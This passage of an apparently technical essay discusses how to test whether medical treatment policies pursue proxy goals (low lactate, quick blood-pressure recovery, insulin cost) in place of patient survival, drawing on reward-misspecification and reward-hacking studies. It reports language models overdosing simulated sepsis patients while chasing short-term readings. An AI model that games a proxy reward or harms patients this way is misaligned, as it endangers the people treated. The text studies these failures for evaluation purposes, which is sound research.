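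The simulator could still support a complete re-specification test. Choudhary and colleagues publish the average measurements for each state, so researchers could add a penalty to the states with high lactate. They could then calculate exactly how a frozen survival policy scores under the new reward, and how many lives a policy trained on that reward would lose. The results would hold only inside the simulator, and Choudhary and colleagues warn against using it to draw conclusions about real treatment. The adrenaline test wouldn't work because the simulator's states don't separate harmless high lactate from the dangerous kind.

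### Reporting lactate separately

MedGym, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has a separate simulator for each of 770 patients with sepsis. Each simulator combines simple equations for the organs with a neural network fitted to the patient's record. MedGym reports SOFA separately from the share of time that lactate stays below its limit, and it doesn't report survival.

One measure can improve while the other does not. One training method produced policies tailored to individual patients, with an average SOFA score of 5.39, compared with 7.20 for a policy trained on the whole population. But the share of time that lactate was below the limit was nearly the same, at 90.3% under the tailored policies and 90.7% under the population policy. Readers can see this difference because Wang and colleagues did not combine the two measures into one score.

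MedGym would need new equations for the adrenaline test. It models the change in lactate *L* as

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=k_7\,\text{vasopressor}+k_8\,h(\text{oxygen})-k_9\,[L]^{+}-k_{10}\,\text{fluid}$$

The *k* terms are positive constants for each patient, *h* grows as blood oxygen falls, and the plus sign means only lactate above a reference level counts. Vasopressors therefore raise lactate and fluid lowers it. Other equations make high lactate worsen blood oxygen, consciousness, urine output and liver function, regardless of what raised it. Apart from the neural network's corrections, lowering lactate almost always helps in this simulator, so a policy with the wrong goal would look much like one with the right goal.

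In a simulator, researchers could split lactate into two parts, one from lack of oxygen and the other from adrenaline, and let only the first harm the organs. The policy would still receive a single lactate reading, so it would have to use the other variables to tell the two kinds apart, as a doctor does.

### Insulin policies with a known wrong reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on nine flawed rewards, or proxies, in four simulated environments, one of which models a patient with type 1 diabetes who needs insulin. They then scored each policy on the reward the designers wanted.

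Later researchers have reused the insulin task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a version in which the proxy is the financial cost of insulin and hospital visits, and the true reward is a standard measure of health risk. A policy trained on the proxy minimises cost but not health risk.

This is reward misspecification, but the experiment can still help test for misgeneralisation because it supplies policies with known rewards. Before using a method to identify an unfamiliar policy's goal, researchers could check that the method distinguishes an insulin policy trained on cost from one trained on health risk.

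Pan and colleagues also looked for sudden drops in the true score as they made the models more capable. A hospital that replaces a policy's network with a larger one should therefore repeat the tests, even if the reward and the records stay the same.

Other follow-up work tries to limit the damage from a bad proxy but does not identify the goal a policy has learned. *Correlated Proxies* keeps the new policy close to a trusted one. Penalizing differences in the actions the two policies choose was hard to tune in some environments, because a penalty strong enough to prevent reward hacking could also prevent improvement. Penalizing differences in how often they reach each combination of state and action worked in every environment. In medicine, this would catch a small change in dosing that leads to a very different patient condition. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated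 Proxies* (2026) uses the same pair of insulin rewards and trains policies to do well in the worst case.

Diabetes simulators also let researchers change the patients while keeping the reward. The one that Frost and colleagues used has 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children, so a team could train on adults and test on children. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simple two-hour glucose forecast to help calculate the training reward, but tests the policy's safety in a fuller simulator of the body. That test may expose a policy that earns its reward only by exploiting errors in the forecast.

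### Language models that chased blood pressure

Quick recovery of blood pressure is another goal that usually agrees with survival. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave three general-purpose language models a simulator that predicts a patient's readings four hours after a proposed dose. The models seemed to pursue this goal, often choosing aggressive treatment that raised blood pressure quickly and overlooking the later risks of too much fluid or vasopressor.

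Four people with training in emergency medicine checked the failures in a sample of 241 stays. o3 overdosed patients in 7.1% of stays, Gemini 3 Flash in 7.8% and GPT-4.1-mini in 10.3%. SepsisAgent, a language model that Wu and colleagues trained to use the simulator, did so in 0.8%.

That comparison left out the three general models without the simulator. A separate evaluation on 725 stays included them, but it reports overdosing on a different scale.

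| Model | Alone | With simulator | With simulator and guideline advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.57% | 1.72% | 0.24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.58% | 2.60% | 1.16% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.18% | 2.87% | 1.60% |

The simulator made little difference to two of the models, so they already tended to overdose without it. Brief advice based on guidelines reduced overdosing in all three. The models may therefore have overdosed because they lacked information about later harm, rather than because they had a fixed goal of raising blood pressure.

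Researchers could separate these explanations by adding patients' expected long-term survival under each dose to the forecast. They would use cases where the higher dose gives better blood pressure after four hours but worse survival. If the model switches to the lower dose, it probably lacked information before. If it keeps choosing the higher dose, there is stronger evidence that it has the wrong goal.

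SepsisAgent's low failure rate doesn't show which goal it pursues either. Its training reward includes Raghu and colleagues' SOFA and lactate terms and a penalty for breaking guidelines. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a 76-year-old man has acceptable blood pressure, good urine output and a slightly raised lactate of 2.6 mmol/L. SepsisAgent compared three fluid doses and chose the highest, citing its predicted lactate and blood pressure, which were the best of the three. This man resembles the patients in the adrenaline test, and the agent gave him the treatment a policy seeking low lactate would choose. One example can't establish a pattern, but it would be a good place to start looking for one.

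### Measuring how well a goal explains the doses

Researchers can also put a number on how well a candidate goal predicts a policy's choices. One such measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness. It imagines an agent that pursues the goal with some degree of consistency and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, if *U*(*s*, *a*) is how well dose *a* serves the goal for a patient in state *s*, the imagined agent chooses doses with probability

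$$p_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta U(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta U(s,a')}}$$

When β is 0, the agent picks doses at random. As β grows, it chooses the best dose for the goal more and more reliably. The measure finds the β that best predicts the real policy's choices, and then calculates how much better the prediction is than guessing among the |*A*| possible doses:

$$\max_{\beta\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log_2 p_\beta(a\mid s)-\log_2\frac{1}{|A|}\right]$$

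With two possible doses, the score runs from 0, when the goal predicts nothing, to 1, when it predicts every choice.

Suppose a policy picks whichever of two doses lowers lactate more 95% of the time, and the choice matters equally for every patient. The dose that lowers lactate more is also better for survival in 98 of every 100 patients, and the other dose is better for the remaining 2.

| Goal | Score over all 100 patients | Score over the 2 patients where the goals conflict |
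|---|---|---|
| Low lactate | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Survival | 0.64 | 0 |

Over all patients, both goals predict the policy's choices well, and sampling error could easily hide the difference between them. The difference is obvious among patients for whom the goals conflict. The measure therefore doesn't replace the adrenaline test, but it can summarise the results, especially when a policy follows neither goal perfectly.

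Scoring one named goal avoids the averaging over every possible reward that Langosco and colleagues' calculation requires, but researchers may leave the real goal off their list. A policy that copies doctors who were trying to lower lactate would also score well on the lactate goal, without having any goal of its own. When treatment takes many steps, calculating the score requires simulating the effects of each dose, so the result depends on the simulator.

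### How realistic must the patient be?

Liventsev, Härmä and Petković (2021) write in *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* that an unrealistic simulator can still be a good benchmark for comparing learning algorithms, but that researchers need an accurate one to find out which treatment helps patients.

One reported sepsis simulator was badly inaccurate. A few treatments were rare in its data, and every patient who received them happened to recover, so in the simulator those treatments guaranteed survival. If a test of goals used this simulator, a sensible policy that avoided those treatments would appear not to have survival as a goal.

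Designers can also build their own beliefs into a simulator. The adrenaline test, for example, explicitly assumes that the patient's lactate is harmless and that extra fluid is harmful. It can show how a policy responds to such a patient, but not that the response would harm a real one.

A simulator's predictions can be implausible, as SepsisAgent's published example shows. The patient's platelet count starts at 151. The simulator predicts that after four hours it will be 59 on a low dose of fluid, 220 on a medium dose and 181 on a very high dose, a pattern that no plausible effect of fluid could explain. After the very high dose, it also predicts a level of −10.7 units per litre for one liver enzyme, which is impossible. A policy's response to such predictions reveals little about how it would treat a patient who could exist.

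Diabetes is easier to simulate than sepsis, but researchers validated the standard diabetes simulator on only 32 people, according to Liventsev and colleagues. More hospital records would not solve the problem because, as Wang and colleagues point out, they show how each patient responded to the treatment received, but not how that patient would have responded to another. Checking those other responses requires trials or independent knowledge of how the body works.

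In an adrenaline test, the recommended doses are more trustworthy than the survival rates. Researchers only need to give a frozen policy a believable set of readings to find out which dose it recommends, but to find out whether that dose leads to more deaths, they also need the simulated patient to respond correctly.

Data from real patients would be even better for testing the doses alone. Some patients in the ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial had high lactate despite normal capillary refill. If the trial recorded enough of the variables that a frozen sepsis policy uses, researchers could enter those patients' readings and compare how often the policy recommends more fluid for them and for patients with high lactate and poor refill. This would need no simulator or off-policy evaluation, and the trial's death rates offer at least some evidence about which choice was better.
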